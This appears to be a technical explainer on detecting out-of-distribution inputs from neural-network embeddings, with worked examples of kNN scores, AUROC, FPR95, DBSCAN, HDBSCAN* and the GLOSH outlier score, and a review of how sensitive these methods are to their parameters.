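# Density- and graph-based clustering for detecting out-of-distribution inputs in embedding spaces

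## What an out-of-distribution detector on embeddings does

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs unlike the data it was trained on. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution (ID). A classifier of food photographs will eventually receive a selfie, and a driving system will meet a scene that its training footage never contained. According to Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the food classifier should reject the selfie instead of naming a dish, and the car should warn the driver and hand over control. One family of detectors makes this decision by turning the input into a point in a high-dimensional space and checking whether points from in-distribution data lie nearby.

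The coordinates of that point are the embedding, the vector a trained model uses to represent an input. The encoder is the model, or part of a model, that produces the embedding. In an image classifier, the encoder is usually everything except the last layer. The encoder of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, and the last layer turns those into one score per class.

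Similar inputs tend to get nearby vectors because the last layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries, so training adjusts the encoder until cats lie in one part of the space and trucks in another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) describes the outcome as features clustered by class. "Similar" here means similar in the respects that training rewarded, which need not be visual likeness. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) points out that a dog can be closer, pixel by pixel, to a cat with the same fur colour than two breeds of cat are to each other. An encoder that has learned features such as whiskers and slit pupils can separate the two animals, but one that didn't need those features in training may place the dog, an OOD input, among the normal points.

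A classifier's own confidence is an unreliable way to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The classifier's final step, the softmax, converts class scores into probabilities that sum to one over the known classes, leaving no probability for "none of these". Li and colleagues give the example of a model that has only learned to tell trucks from cars. It may confidently label a dog a truck if the features that separate trucks from cars happen to match some of the dog's features.

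*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for a large class of networks, confidence tends to 100% in almost every direction as the input moves away from the data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. When an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays inside a single region. The score of class k there is α(v_k·x) + a_k, so the gap between the top class and any other grows linearly with α. The softmax responds exponentially to these gaps. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the top class 88%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. The proof assumes that inputs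 are unbounded and that slopes differ between classes. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly cover images, where the evidence for overconfidence is experimental.

Distances to stored examples do not have to sum to anything. A selfie can be far from every dish at once.

### Outliers, OOD inputs and errors

An outlier, an OOD input and an error are different things. An outlier is a rare point within the distribution. In Ruff and colleagues' example, the distribution is cats and the outlier is a LaPerm, a rare breed. A LaPerm is still a cat, so a classifier that labels it "cat" is right.

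An OOD input comes from a different distribution from the training data, but the model may still handle it well. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At a brightness factor of 2, the classifier still labelled 80.4% of the images correctly, down from 93.7% without the change, and it labelled one cat correctly even at a factor of 4.

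A classifier can make an error on an input that is neither rare nor foreign. Guérin and colleagues give the example of an unaltered frog image from the test set, which the same classifier got wrong even though the image is similar to the training data.

A detector can do one of these jobs well and another poorly. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true ID and OOD labels, then counted how many of the classifier's errors it would have stopped. When the OOD images showed new classes, it typically let more than 7% of the errors through, all of them on ID images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found a similar split in a real detector across 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50. A nearest-neighbour score separated OOD from ID images with an AUROC (a ranking measure on which 50% is chance) of 87.93%, but separated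 the models' mistakes from their correct answers with an AUROC of only 63.15%. Plain softmax confidence did the second job much better, at 84.75%.

Whether a strange point is an outlier or OOD depends on which distribution it came from, and a single vector doesn't show that. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines OOD for whole distributions. One distribution is OOD relative to another when nearly all of its probability falls where the other has practically none. A detector can use only the point and its surroundings, so it may flag the LaPerm for the same reason it flags a dog.

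Researchers also sort OOD inputs by what has changed. Under semantic shift, the classes are new, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an aeroplane. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, through blur, weather, a different camera or a switch from photographs to drawings. Most researchers want detectors to flag only semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred dog as ID because the classifier should still call it a dog. The brightened cat above is therefore ID in their sense, though OOD in the broad sense. Yang and colleagues allow an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where rejecting anything that departs from the training data can be sensible. Distance in the embedding space alone does not distinguish the two kinds of shift.

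Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the reference data, while far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it at all. For CIFAR-10, photographs of other objects are near-OOD, and handwritten digits and close-ups of textures are far-OOD. Papers draw the line between the two groups differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines near-OOD inputs as having only semantic shift and far-OOD inputs as also having obvious covariate shift. In the benchmark's next version, Zhang and colleagues found the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger image collection, too varied for grouping by meaning, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder on that benchmark partly by construction. *COMBOOD* (2026), a paper on a combined distance score, instead defines far-OOD inputs as those far from the training data in the embedding space, so the label depends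 on the encoder. The grouping still matters for interpreting results, because in the analysis by Krumpl and colleagues the category of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor.

### From input to alarm

To add a detector to a food classifier already in service, the operator first runs normal images, usually the training images, through the encoder and stores the resulting vectors. These form the reference set, against which the detector compares each new input. The encoder stays frozen, and nobody needs to collect selfies in advance. Krumpl and colleagues consider such "post-hoc" methods practical because they require no retraining, don't reduce accuracy on the original task and need no OOD data, which by definition nobody has seen yet.

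When a new image arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector and the detector compares that vector with the reference set. *Catalyst* (2026) describes a detector that computes the straight-line distance from the new vector to every stored one and averages the k smallest. Other versions use only the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, called the kNN distance. If the three nearest reference points lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.4 and the kNN distance for k = 3 is 0.7. Both scores rise as the k nearest reference points get farther away. Some methods return a verdict instead of a graded score, as DBSCAN does when it labels a point as noise.

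The detector flags an input if its score is at least a threshold λ and accepts it otherwise. The system's designer chooses what happens to a flagged input. The system can reject it, defer to a person or a more cautious procedure, or keep the prediction and queue the input for later review.

Ruff and colleagues write p⁺(x) for the probability density of normal data at x and define anomalies as the points where p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for some small τ. Detectors rely on the concentration assumption, which holds that the remaining region, where normal data is dense, takes up only a small part of the space. Normal data can still occur outside that region. For example, a bell curve extends over the whole number line, but about 95% of its probability lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Detectors on embeddings cannot observe p⁺, so they estimate it from the spacing of the reference points and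 treat a long distance to the nearest neighbours as a sign of low density.

The assumption that unusual inputs are spread thinly is weaker than the assumption that normal data is dense, because anomalies can also cluster. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that many classic methods implicitly treat anomalies as uniform noise, and finds that this does not seem to carry over to deep networks when the anomalies are natural photographs. A detector that relies on both assumptions wrongly flags normal inputs in sparse regions and misses OOD inputs that the encoder places in dense ones.

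### Measuring a detector

The detector's false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it lets through. The share of flagged inputs that are actually OOD depends on both rates and on how common OOD inputs are.

Suppose a detector scores ten inputs, six known to be ID and four known to be OOD, and a higher score means more anomalous. The ID inputs score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD inputs score 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.2.

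| Threshold λ | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.6 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 1.0 | 0 of 6 (0%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) compares detectors without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half (Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*). The six ID and four OOD scores form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The OOD score of 1.2 is higher than all six ID scores, 0.8 and 0.7 are each higher than five, and 0.4 is higher than three and ties with one. The total is 6 + 5 + 5 + 3.5 = 19.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.81. A perfect detector gets 1, and one no better than chance gets 0.5. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, scoring inputs by the length of their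 embedding alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.500.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at a single threshold, the one at which it accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is therefore the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. With six ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all six, so the threshold must be above 0.9. Three of the four OOD inputs then pass, and FPR95 is 75%.

An AUROC of 0.81 can occur alongside an FPR95 of 75% even in large samples. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested softmax confidence as a detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using cropped images from another collection as the OOD inputs. AUROC was 95.3%, but the detector accepted 34.7% of the OOD images at the threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images.

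FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", is easy to misread because papers disagree on which class is positive. Liang and colleagues call ID inputs positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepted. The first version of OpenOOD follows them, but Zhang and colleagues, in the second version, call OOD inputs positive. Read literally, FPR95 then means the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is 50% instead of 75% on the ten scores above. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs that pass as ID but then describes it as a tendency towards false alarms, which is inconsistent because an accepted OOD input raises no alarm. The direction of the score also varies, and *MOOD* flips signs so that a higher score means more ID-like. From here on, a higher score always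 means more anomalous, "false alarm" and "miss" have the meanings given above, and FPR95 is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Where the methods come from

The problem of detecting outliers is much older than neural networks. Ruff and colleagues date the first formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) begin with a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that appears to deviate markedly from the rest of its sample. They note that this definition does not specify how to measure the deviation, in which space, or how much counts as marked. In the 1990s, data-mining researchers turned such definitions into algorithms that need little more than a way to measure distance. DBSCAN appeared in 1996, and the local outlier factor,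 which compares a point's density with that of its neighbours, appeared in 2000.

Research on detecting out-of-distribution inputs to neural networks began in earnest around 2016, when Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed softmax confidence as a baseline detector. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues used the classifier's embeddings instead of its output. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and measured an input's distance to the nearest one. Yiyou Sun and colleagues later replaced the fitted distributions with plain nearest-neighbour distances, which improved accuracy and reduced computation, according to *COMBOOD*. *MOOD* likewise applies the local outlier factor, with 20 neighbours, to the embeddings of its materials models.

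The older algorithms, however, were developed for a somewhat different task. In outlier detection, as Yang and colleagues define it, the analyst has all the observations together and picks out the unusual ones. An OOD detector must judge inputs that arrive after its reference set is complete.

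## How DBSCAN and HDBSCAN mark points as noise

DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) groups points that lie close together and labels any point in no cluster as noise. Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996), in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*, designed the method to find groups in spatial data, such as houses along a river, and noise was whatever remained. In OOD detection, the noise label is the useful output, because the clusters represent normal data and the detector flags points outside them.

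### How DBSCAN grows a cluster

In DBSCAN, the user sets a radius ε and a count minPts. A point's ε-neighbourhood contains every point within distance ε of it, including the point itself. A core point has at least minPts points in its neighbourhood. A border point has fewer but lies within ε of a core point. DBSCAN marks a point as noise if its neighbourhood holds fewer than minPts points and none of them is a core point.

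DBSCAN builds clusters outward from core points. Ester and colleagues call a point directly density-reachable from a core point if it lies in that core point's ε-neighbourhood, and density-reachable if a chain of such steps leads to it from the core point. Each step must start at a core point, so a border point can end a chain but never extend it. A cluster is everything density-reachable from one of its core points, and any of its core points gives the same cluster.

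This example uses nine points on a line, at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 9.0, with ε = 0.5 and minPts = 4. DBSCAN visits them from left to right. The point at 1.0 has only three points in its neighbourhood (1.0, 1.2 and 1.4), so DBSCAN provisionally labels it noise. The point at 1.2 has four (1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6) and starts a cluster. All its neighbours join, including 1.0, which changes from noise to a border point.

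DBSCAN then checks the new members. The point at 1.4 is a core point but adds no new neighbours. The point at 1.6 is also a core point and adds 2.0, which is 0.4 away. The neighbourhood of 2.0 contains only 1.6 and 2.0, so 2.0 is a border point and the cluster stops growing. The points at 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 each have only three points in their neighbourhoods, none of which is a core point, so DBSCAN marks them as noise. It also marks 9.0 as noise.

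The three points near 5 are closer together than any points in the cluster, but they are too few to reach the required count of four. If a tenth point is added at 5.3, all four points in that group become core points and form a second cluster, leaving only 9.0 as noise. A noise label can therefore mean that a point is isolated, or that it has close neighbours but too few of them.

DBSCAN assigns a border point within reach of two clusters to whichever cluster it finds first. The order in which it visits points does not affect which ones it marks as noise.

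### The density level behind the label

DBSCAN approximates the definition of anomalies as points where the density of normal data is at most τ, with ε and minPts setting that level. Jiang (2017), in *Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN*, uses a standard estimate of the density at a point x:

f(x) = k / (n · v_d · r_k(x)^d)

Here n is the number of points, d the dimension and v_d the volume of a ball of radius 1. The distance r_k(x) is the radius at which a ball around x first contains k points. The formula divides the share of the data in that ball, k/n, by the ball's volume. If k equals minPts, r_k(x) is the core distance, the smallest radius at which x becomes a core point. Having a core distance of at most ε is then the same as having an estimated density of at least

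τ = minPts / (n · v_d · ε^d).

In the nine-point example, τ = 4 / (9 × 2 × 0.5) = 0.44, where 2 is the length of a one-dimensional "ball" of radius 1. The point at 1.4 has a core distance of 0.4 and an estimated density of 0.56, which is above τ. The estimated densities at 1.0 and 9.0 are 0.37 and 0.06, both below τ. DBSCAN still includes the point at 1.0 in the cluster as a border point, so its clusters extend slightly beyond the region where the estimated density exceeds τ.

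Jiang proves that DBSCAN recovers the separate pieces of this region with an error that shrinks as the sample grows, provided that ε and minPts suit the level and that wide enough regions of low density separate the pieces. The proof uses a somewhat larger ε than the formula above to allow for sampling error. *DBSCAN* (2017), a theoretical paper of the same name, shows that in a simplified setting the algorithm is equivalent to the Devroye–Wise estimator, an older estimator of high-density regions. The paper also proves that, when the density jumps at the chosen level, no method can locate the region from a substantially smaller jump than DBSCAN needs.

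By this formula, doubling the reference set without changing ε or minPts halves the density level τ, so points that were noise can become normal. In *Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise (DBSCAN) and Related Algorithms*, the manual for an R package, Hahsler and Piekenbrock (2025) therefore advise a larger minPts or a smaller ε for larger datasets.

Dimension matters more, because ε enters the formula as ε^d. A 10% larger ε lowers τ by 9% on a line and by a factor of 6.7 in 20 dimensions. In Jiang's result, d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates if the points lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface. Jiang offers this as an explanation of why DBSCAN can work on data with many coordinates, although density estimates get worse quickly as the intrinsic dimension grows.

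### Choosing ε from the data

Since nobody knows the right density level in advance, Ester and colleagues proposed choosing ε from a graph. The user computes each point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and plots these distances from largest to smallest. Isolated points form a steep slope on the left, clustered points form a flat stretch on the right, and ε is the distance at which the curve flattens.

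Hahsler and Piekenbrock set k to minPts − 1, because minPts counts the point itself and k does not. For the nine points, the sorted third-neighbour distances are 4.0, 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. The sharp drop from 3.0 to 0.8 suggests ε = 0.8. The choice is easy here because any ε from 0.4 to just below 3.0 gives the same four noise points. At ε = 3.0, the point at 5.0 becomes a core point and links the two groups, leaving only the point at 9.0 as noise. A curve that declines smoothly has no obvious cutoff.

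Ester and colleagues considered the bend in the k-distance graph hard to detect automatically, so they left the choice to the user. If the user can estimate the percentage of noise in the data, their procedure proposes a matching ε. In their tests, they entered 0% for two synthetic datasets and 10% for a third. On a reference set that contains only normal data, this percentage works roughly like a target false-alarm rate. If the user enters 5%, about 5% of the normal points will not be core points at the proposed ε, and DBSCAN labels these as noise unless they are border points. The graph does not show how far away OOD inputs will be.

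Choosing minPts is harder for embeddings than for two-dimensional data. Ester and colleagues fixed it at 4 in two dimensions because their k-distance graphs changed little for larger k. Hahsler and Piekenbrock give a rule of at least the number of dimensions plus one, and mention earlier examples that use twice the number of dimensions. Taken literally, the first rule requires at least 2,049 points within ε for a 2,048-dimensional ResNet-50 embedding, so a normal class with fewer stored images could never form a cluster by itself. Ester and colleagues' 1996 paper left high-dimensional feature spaces, and the shape of the k-distance graph in them, to future research.

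Hahsler and Piekenbrock also show how to choose ε automatically by running DBSCAN over a grid of values and keeping the one with the highest DBCV (density-based clustering validation) index. The index runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are compact compared with the gaps between them. Noise points lower it, so this method favours values of ε that put more of the data into clusters. That is reasonable for describing a dataset, but it could make a detector accept points it should flag.

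### When normal classes differ in density

DBSCAN uses one ε, and therefore one density level, for the whole space. Ester and colleagues recommended choosing ε for the "thinnest" cluster, the least dense one that should not count as noise. They acknowledged that two clusters of different density may then merge if they are close together, and suggested running DBSCAN again inside the merged cluster with a higher minPts.

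When normal classes differ in density, a single ε can cause detection errors even if no classes merge. Suppose one normal class has points every 0.1 along a line and another has points every 1.0. With minPts = 4, a point inside the first class has a core distance of 0.2, and one inside the second has a core distance of 2.0. If ε is 0.2, DBSCAN labels the entire second class as noise, so all its members are false alarms. If ε is 2.0, both classes form clusters, but an OOD point 1.5 beyond the edge of the dense class also counts as normal, even though that distance is 15 times the spacing within the class.

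*A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) describes a synthetic dataset in which no value of ε allowed DBSCAN*, a variant of DBSCAN without border points, to find one of the clusters while keeping the others separate. At the chosen ε, DBSCAN* labelled that whole cluster as noise. The result still scored a perfect 1 on the adjusted Rand index (ARI), a standard measure of agreement between a clustering and the true groups, which is possible because the index can treat the noise points as one more group. An out-of-distribution detector built on the same clustering would flag every point in that cluster.

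OPTICS (1999) handles varying densities by ordering the points so that close neighbours stay together. For each point, it records the distance at which the point can be reached from those before it. On a plot of these distances, clusters appear as valleys, with denser clusters forming deeper ones, and points outside every valley are noise. Cutting the plot horizontally at a given height gives approximately the clusters that DBSCAN would find with that height as its radius.

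### HDBSCAN*, a hierarchy over every radius

Campello, Moulavi and Sander (2013) introduced HDBSCAN, now often written HDBSCAN*, in *Density-Based Clustering Based on Hierarchical Density Estimates*. HDBSCAN considers all values of ε and can take different clusters from different density levels. They first removed the border-point category from DBSCAN, because a border point's estimated density is below the level that defines the cluster. In the resulting DBSCAN*, every point that is not a core point is noise. In the nine-point example at ε = 0.5, the points 1.0 and 2.0 also become noise, for a total of six noise points.

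The method can be followed on the ten-point version of the example, which includes 5.3, again with minPts = 4.

HDBSCAN* first finds the core distance of every point. In the first group, this distance is 0.4 for the points at 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, 0.6 for the point at 1.0, and 0.8 for the point at 2.0. In the second group, it is 0.2 for the points at 5.1 and 5.2, and 0.3 for those at 5.0 and 5.3. The isolated point at 9.0 has a core distance of 3.9.

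**Mutual reachability distances.** For each pair of points a and b, HDBSCAN* replaces the ordinary distance with

max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}.

The mutual reachability distance between two points is the smallest ε at which both are core points and lie in each other's neighbourhoods. For 5.1 and 5.2 it is max{0.2, 0.2, 0.1} = 0.2. For 2.0 and 5.0 it is max{0.8, 0.3, 3.0} = 3.0. This distance keeps points in sparse regions far from all other points, so a stray point between two clusters is less likely to join them at too small an ε.

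HDBSCAN* then builds a **minimum spanning tree**, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. The links have lengths 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the first group, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 in the second. A link of 3.0 joins the two groups, and a link of 3.9 attaches the point at 9.0.

HDBSCAN builds its hierarchy by removing the tree's links from longest to shortest, which covers every possible radius ε in one pass. Once every link longer than a given ε is gone, the connected groups of core points that remain are exactly the clusters DBSCAN* would find at that ε.

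Most breaks in the tree detach only a few stray points, so the user sets a **minimum cluster size**, here 4. The algorithm treats any smaller piece as points falling out of a cluster that otherwise continues. Removing the link of 3.9 drops the point 9.0 out of the cluster of all points. Removing the link of 3.0 leaves groups of five and four points, both large enough, so this is a true split into two new clusters.

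**Selection by stability.** Clusters from different levels can be nested, so HDBSCAN* uses stability to choose among them. It measures density as λ = 1/ε, which is not the alarm threshold λ of the previous section. A cluster's stability is the sum, over its points, of the difference between the λ at which the point leaves and the λ at which the cluster first appeared.

Both clusters in the example appear at λ = 1/3.0 = 0.33. In the first, the point at 2.0 leaves at λ = 1/0.8 = 1.25. The other four points leave at λ = 1/0.6 = 1.67, because only three points remain once the point at 1.0 drops out. The cluster's stability is (1.25 − 0.33) + 4 × (1.67 − 0.33) = 6.25, calculated without rounding. The second cluster lasts until λ = 1/0.3 = 3.33, so its stability is 4 × (3.33 − 0.33) = 12. The algorithm works upwards from the smallest clusters and keeps a parent only if its stability is at least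 the highest total stability available from the clusters inside it.

HDBSCAN labels a point as noise if it belongs to no selected cluster. In the example, only the point at 9.0 is noise. The points at 1.0 and 2.0 belong to the first cluster because they were members when it appeared, even though DBSCAN* at ε = 0.5 labels them as noise.

The label therefore depends on more than the density around a point. A point that falls out of a parent cluster before the parent splits is a cluster member if the algorithm selects the parent, but noise if it selects the children. If a change elsewhere in the data reverses this choice, the point's label can change even though the point and its neighbours have not moved.

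HDBSCAN can also mark every point as noise when the reference set has only one kind of normal data, because Campello and colleagues exclude the cluster of all points from the selection. In the original nine-point set, the three points near 5 fall out one at a time, so the tree never splits and all nine points are noise. Raising the minimum cluster size from 4 to 5 has the same effect on the ten-point set, because the group near 5 is then too small to count as a cluster. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, lists the ability to return a single cluster, or none, among HDBSCAN's advantages. A program can return a single cluster from a tree with no split only if it allows the cluster of all points to be selected.

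Selecting clusters by stability tends to produce clusters that are too large, according to *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), a paper on finding groups of stars. The common alternative keeps the leaves, the clusters at the ends of the tree's branches, but the same paper says these have no stability guarantee and are highly susceptible to random density fluctuations. In a detector, oversized clusters would tend to cause misses, and small leaf clusters would tend to cause false alarms by leaving more normal data outside.

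### GLOSH, a graded score from the same tree

Campello, Moulavi and colleagues (2015), in *Hierarchical density estimates for data clustering, visualization, and outlier detection*, presented a framework that also covers outlier detection. Its outlier score is GLOSH (global-local outlier score from hierarchies), which compares the density at a point with the highest density in the nearest cluster of the hierarchy:

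GLOSH(x) = 1 − λ(x) / λmax(C)

Here λ(x) is the inverse of the core distance of x. C is the cluster that contains x at the smallest ε for which x is a core point, and λmax(C) is the inverse core distance of the densest point in C. The score is 0 for that densest point and approaches 1 for points whose surroundings are much sparser.

The point at 9.0 in the ten-point example has a core distance of 3.9. At that radius the cluster contains all ten points, the densest of which have a core distance of 0.2. Its score is therefore 1 − (1/3.9)/(1/0.2) = 1 − 0.256/5 = 0.95. The point at 2.0 belongs to the first group when it becomes a core point, so its score is 1 − 1.25/2.5 = 0.50.

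| Point | Core distance | DBSCAN, ε = 0.5 | HDBSCAN* | GLOSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | Border | First cluster | 0.33 |
| 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 0.4 | Core | First cluster | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | Border | First cluster | 0.50 |
| 5.0, 5.3 | 0.3 | Core | Second cluster | 0.33 |
| 5.1, 5.2 | 0.2 | Core | Second cluster | 0 |
| 9.0 | 3.9 | Noise | Noise | 0.95 |

The point at 1.0 has twice the core distance of the point at 5.0, but they get the same score. Each is one and a half times as far from its neighbours as the densest points in its cluster are from theirs. The score is called "local" because it compares each point with its own cluster, so it works when normal classes have different densities. The local outlier factor (LOF) has the same aim but compares each point with a fixed number of neighbours instead of its cluster.

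GLOSH has the same weakness as the noise label when a small group is near the minimum count. Before 5.3 is added, the fourth-closest point to 5.1, counting 5.1 itself, is at 2.0, so the core distance of 5.1 is 3.1 and its score is 1 − 0.4/3.1 = 0.87. Adding 5.3 lowers that score to 0.

The scikit-learn-contrib HDBSCAN library calculates a GLOSH score for each point in the fitted data. Its documentation recommends treating points with scores in the upper quantiles as outliers, so the user has to decide in advance what share of the data to flag.

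### How GLOSH changes with minPts

Ghosh, Naldi and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Parameter-free Outlier Detection using HDBSCAN\* Outlier Profiles*, measured how much the ranking of outliers depends on minPts. They added artificial outliers to the normal points from 15 real and three synthetic datasets. Global outliers were scattered widely around the data. Local outliers came from a model of the normal data with its spread enlarged fivefold, so many lay close to normal points. Clumps were small groups of similar outliers. Including a version of each real dataset with mixed outlier types, this made 69 test sets.

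They measured precision at n, the share of real outliers among the n highest-scoring points, where n is the true number of outliers. The same score performed quite differently across three of the test sets.

| Test set | minPts = 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup texts, global outliers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Letter data, clumps | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |
| Banana-shaped clusters, local outliers | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

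On the letter data, precision falls to zero when minPts is 50 and is perfect when it is 100. As with the three points near 5 in the worked example, once minPts exceeds the number of outliers in a clump, their core distances extend to the normal data and their scores rise. Local outliers can need a smaller minPts, because they lie so close to the normal points that a large neighbourhood hides the difference, and some then score lower than normal points.

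Ghosh and colleagues found that outlier scores fluctuate between consecutive minPts values when minPts is small, then stabilize as it grows. Precision tended to peak where the fluctuation ended. Their selection rule, Auto-GLOSH, uses this pattern to choose minPts without labelled outliers. It computes the scores for every minPts from 2 to 100, sorts each set, and measures the dissimilarity between consecutive sets as one minus the absolute value of their correlation. Plotted against minPts, the dissimilarity drops and then flattens. Auto-GLOSH picks the minPts value at the bend, defined as the point farthest from a straight line between the curve's peak and its end.

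With this choice, precision was perfect on 17 of 18 test sets with global outliers and 16 of 18 with clumps. On local outliers, it was perfect on only 3 of 18 and fell as low as 0.22. On the 15 mixed sets, it was perfect on 10 and never below 0.76. Auto-GLOSH usually matched or nearly matched GLOSH's best result at any minPts, so most of the failures on local outliers come from the GLOSH score itself. On one medical dataset, LOF found every local outlier at each neighbourhood size tested, while Auto-GLOSH reached a precision of 0.66.

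A second rule, POLAR, sets the threshold. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the "knee" where they begin to climb steeply. Using the knee as the threshold caught every outlier in almost all the test sets but raised many false alarms. On images of zips with global outliers, for example, the reported F-measure of 0.60 at perfect recall implies that over half of the flagged points were normal. POLAR therefore fits a straight line to the scores before the knee and extends it to the end of the sorted list. The score nearest to the line's final height becomes a stricter threshold. This threshold eliminated all the false alarms on the zip images, but it often missed local outliers that the knee had caught. On the banana-shaped data, the share of local outliers caught fell from 92% to 53%.

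Ghosh and colleagues obtained these results on outliers they generated to fit standard definitions. They generated them because GLOSH, LOF and the other methods they tried did poorly on the labelled outliers in most of the 15 real datasets. Those outliers are members of a class that earlier researchers had downsampled. Even with the best minPts, the median precision of GLOSH on them was 0.40, and on the newsgroup texts it was 0.13. Ghosh and colleagues argue that many of these points are not outliers in the statistical sense. That is a fair reason to exclude them from a study of outlier types, but they are a closer test of OOD detection, which is supposed to catch members of an unfamiliar class. On 12 of the 15 datasets, GLOSH and the plain distance to the k-th neighbour had the same best precision to two decimal places, so the hierarchy added almost nothing on those datasets.

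### Parameter choice after HDBSCAN*

Researchers disagree about how sensitive HDBSCAN* is to its settings. *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017), which brought the algorithm's running time close to DBSCAN's, describes the parameters as intuitive and fairly robust. *Multi-Resolution Clustering with PLSCAN*, in the documentation for the newer fast_hdbscan library, calls choosing the minimum cluster size "one of the trickiest aspects" of using HDBSCAN.

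Researchers also disagree about how sensitive the results are to minPts. *Efficient Computation of Multiple Density-Based Clustering Hierarchies* (Araujo Neto, Sander and Campello, 2017) reports that a small change in minPts typically alters the cluster structure little or not at all, although a good value can be hard to find. Ghosh and colleagues write that even small changes can produce very different partitions. Part of the disagreement comes from what each group is looking at. A cluster of a thousand points is still recognisable after losing twenty of them to noise, but a detector would now flag those twenty as out-of-distribution.

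Araujo Neto and colleagues replace the full graph of distances with a much smaller one that keeps the necessary links. Their method produces more than a hundred hierarchies with about as much computation as running HDBSCAN* twice, so an operator can see which points are noise at nearly every setting and which are noise at only a few.

Software often splits minPts into two settings: min_samples, the neighbour count, and min_cluster_size, the smallest permitted cluster. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, tested both settings in 11,760 HDBSCAN fits to text embeddings. The fits covered 12 topics, with min_cluster_size from 3 to 100 and min_samples from 1 to 10. The median number of clusters never fell below 3.5, and it stayed at 8 or more for min_cluster_size up to 15. This was stable enough for the study to check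 whether the answers formed more than two clusters. It is weaker evidence that an out-of-distribution detector would be stable, because the number of clusters can stay the same while many points move in or out of the noise.

The share of points marked as noise depends on the settings. *Nearby stellar substructures in the Galactic halo from DESI Milky Way Survey* (2025) explains that a larger min_samples marks more points as noise. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) used HDBSCAN to sort texts into topics and chose its settings partly to keep the number of outliers low. In contrast, *MorphoCluster* (2020) reports that HDBSCAN* rejected most of the objects in its plankton images as noise, which was useful because the remaining clusters were very pure and people could label them quickly. An out-of-distribution detector that flagged every noise point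 from this clustering would have flagged most of an ordinary plankton collection.

Two of these studies also show how to avoid relying on a single setting. *Clustering without clusters* varied the minimum cluster size from 0.25% to 12% of the data and recorded the noise share at each step, over repeated runs. The Milky Way study created 500 artificial star populations with planted groups and looked for the settings that gave the best clustering. Its approach is harder to apply to OOD detection because it requires a realistic simulation of OOD inputs that nobody has seen yet. *Clustering without clusters* also warns that a "noise" segment of a brain recording need not be electrically noisy.

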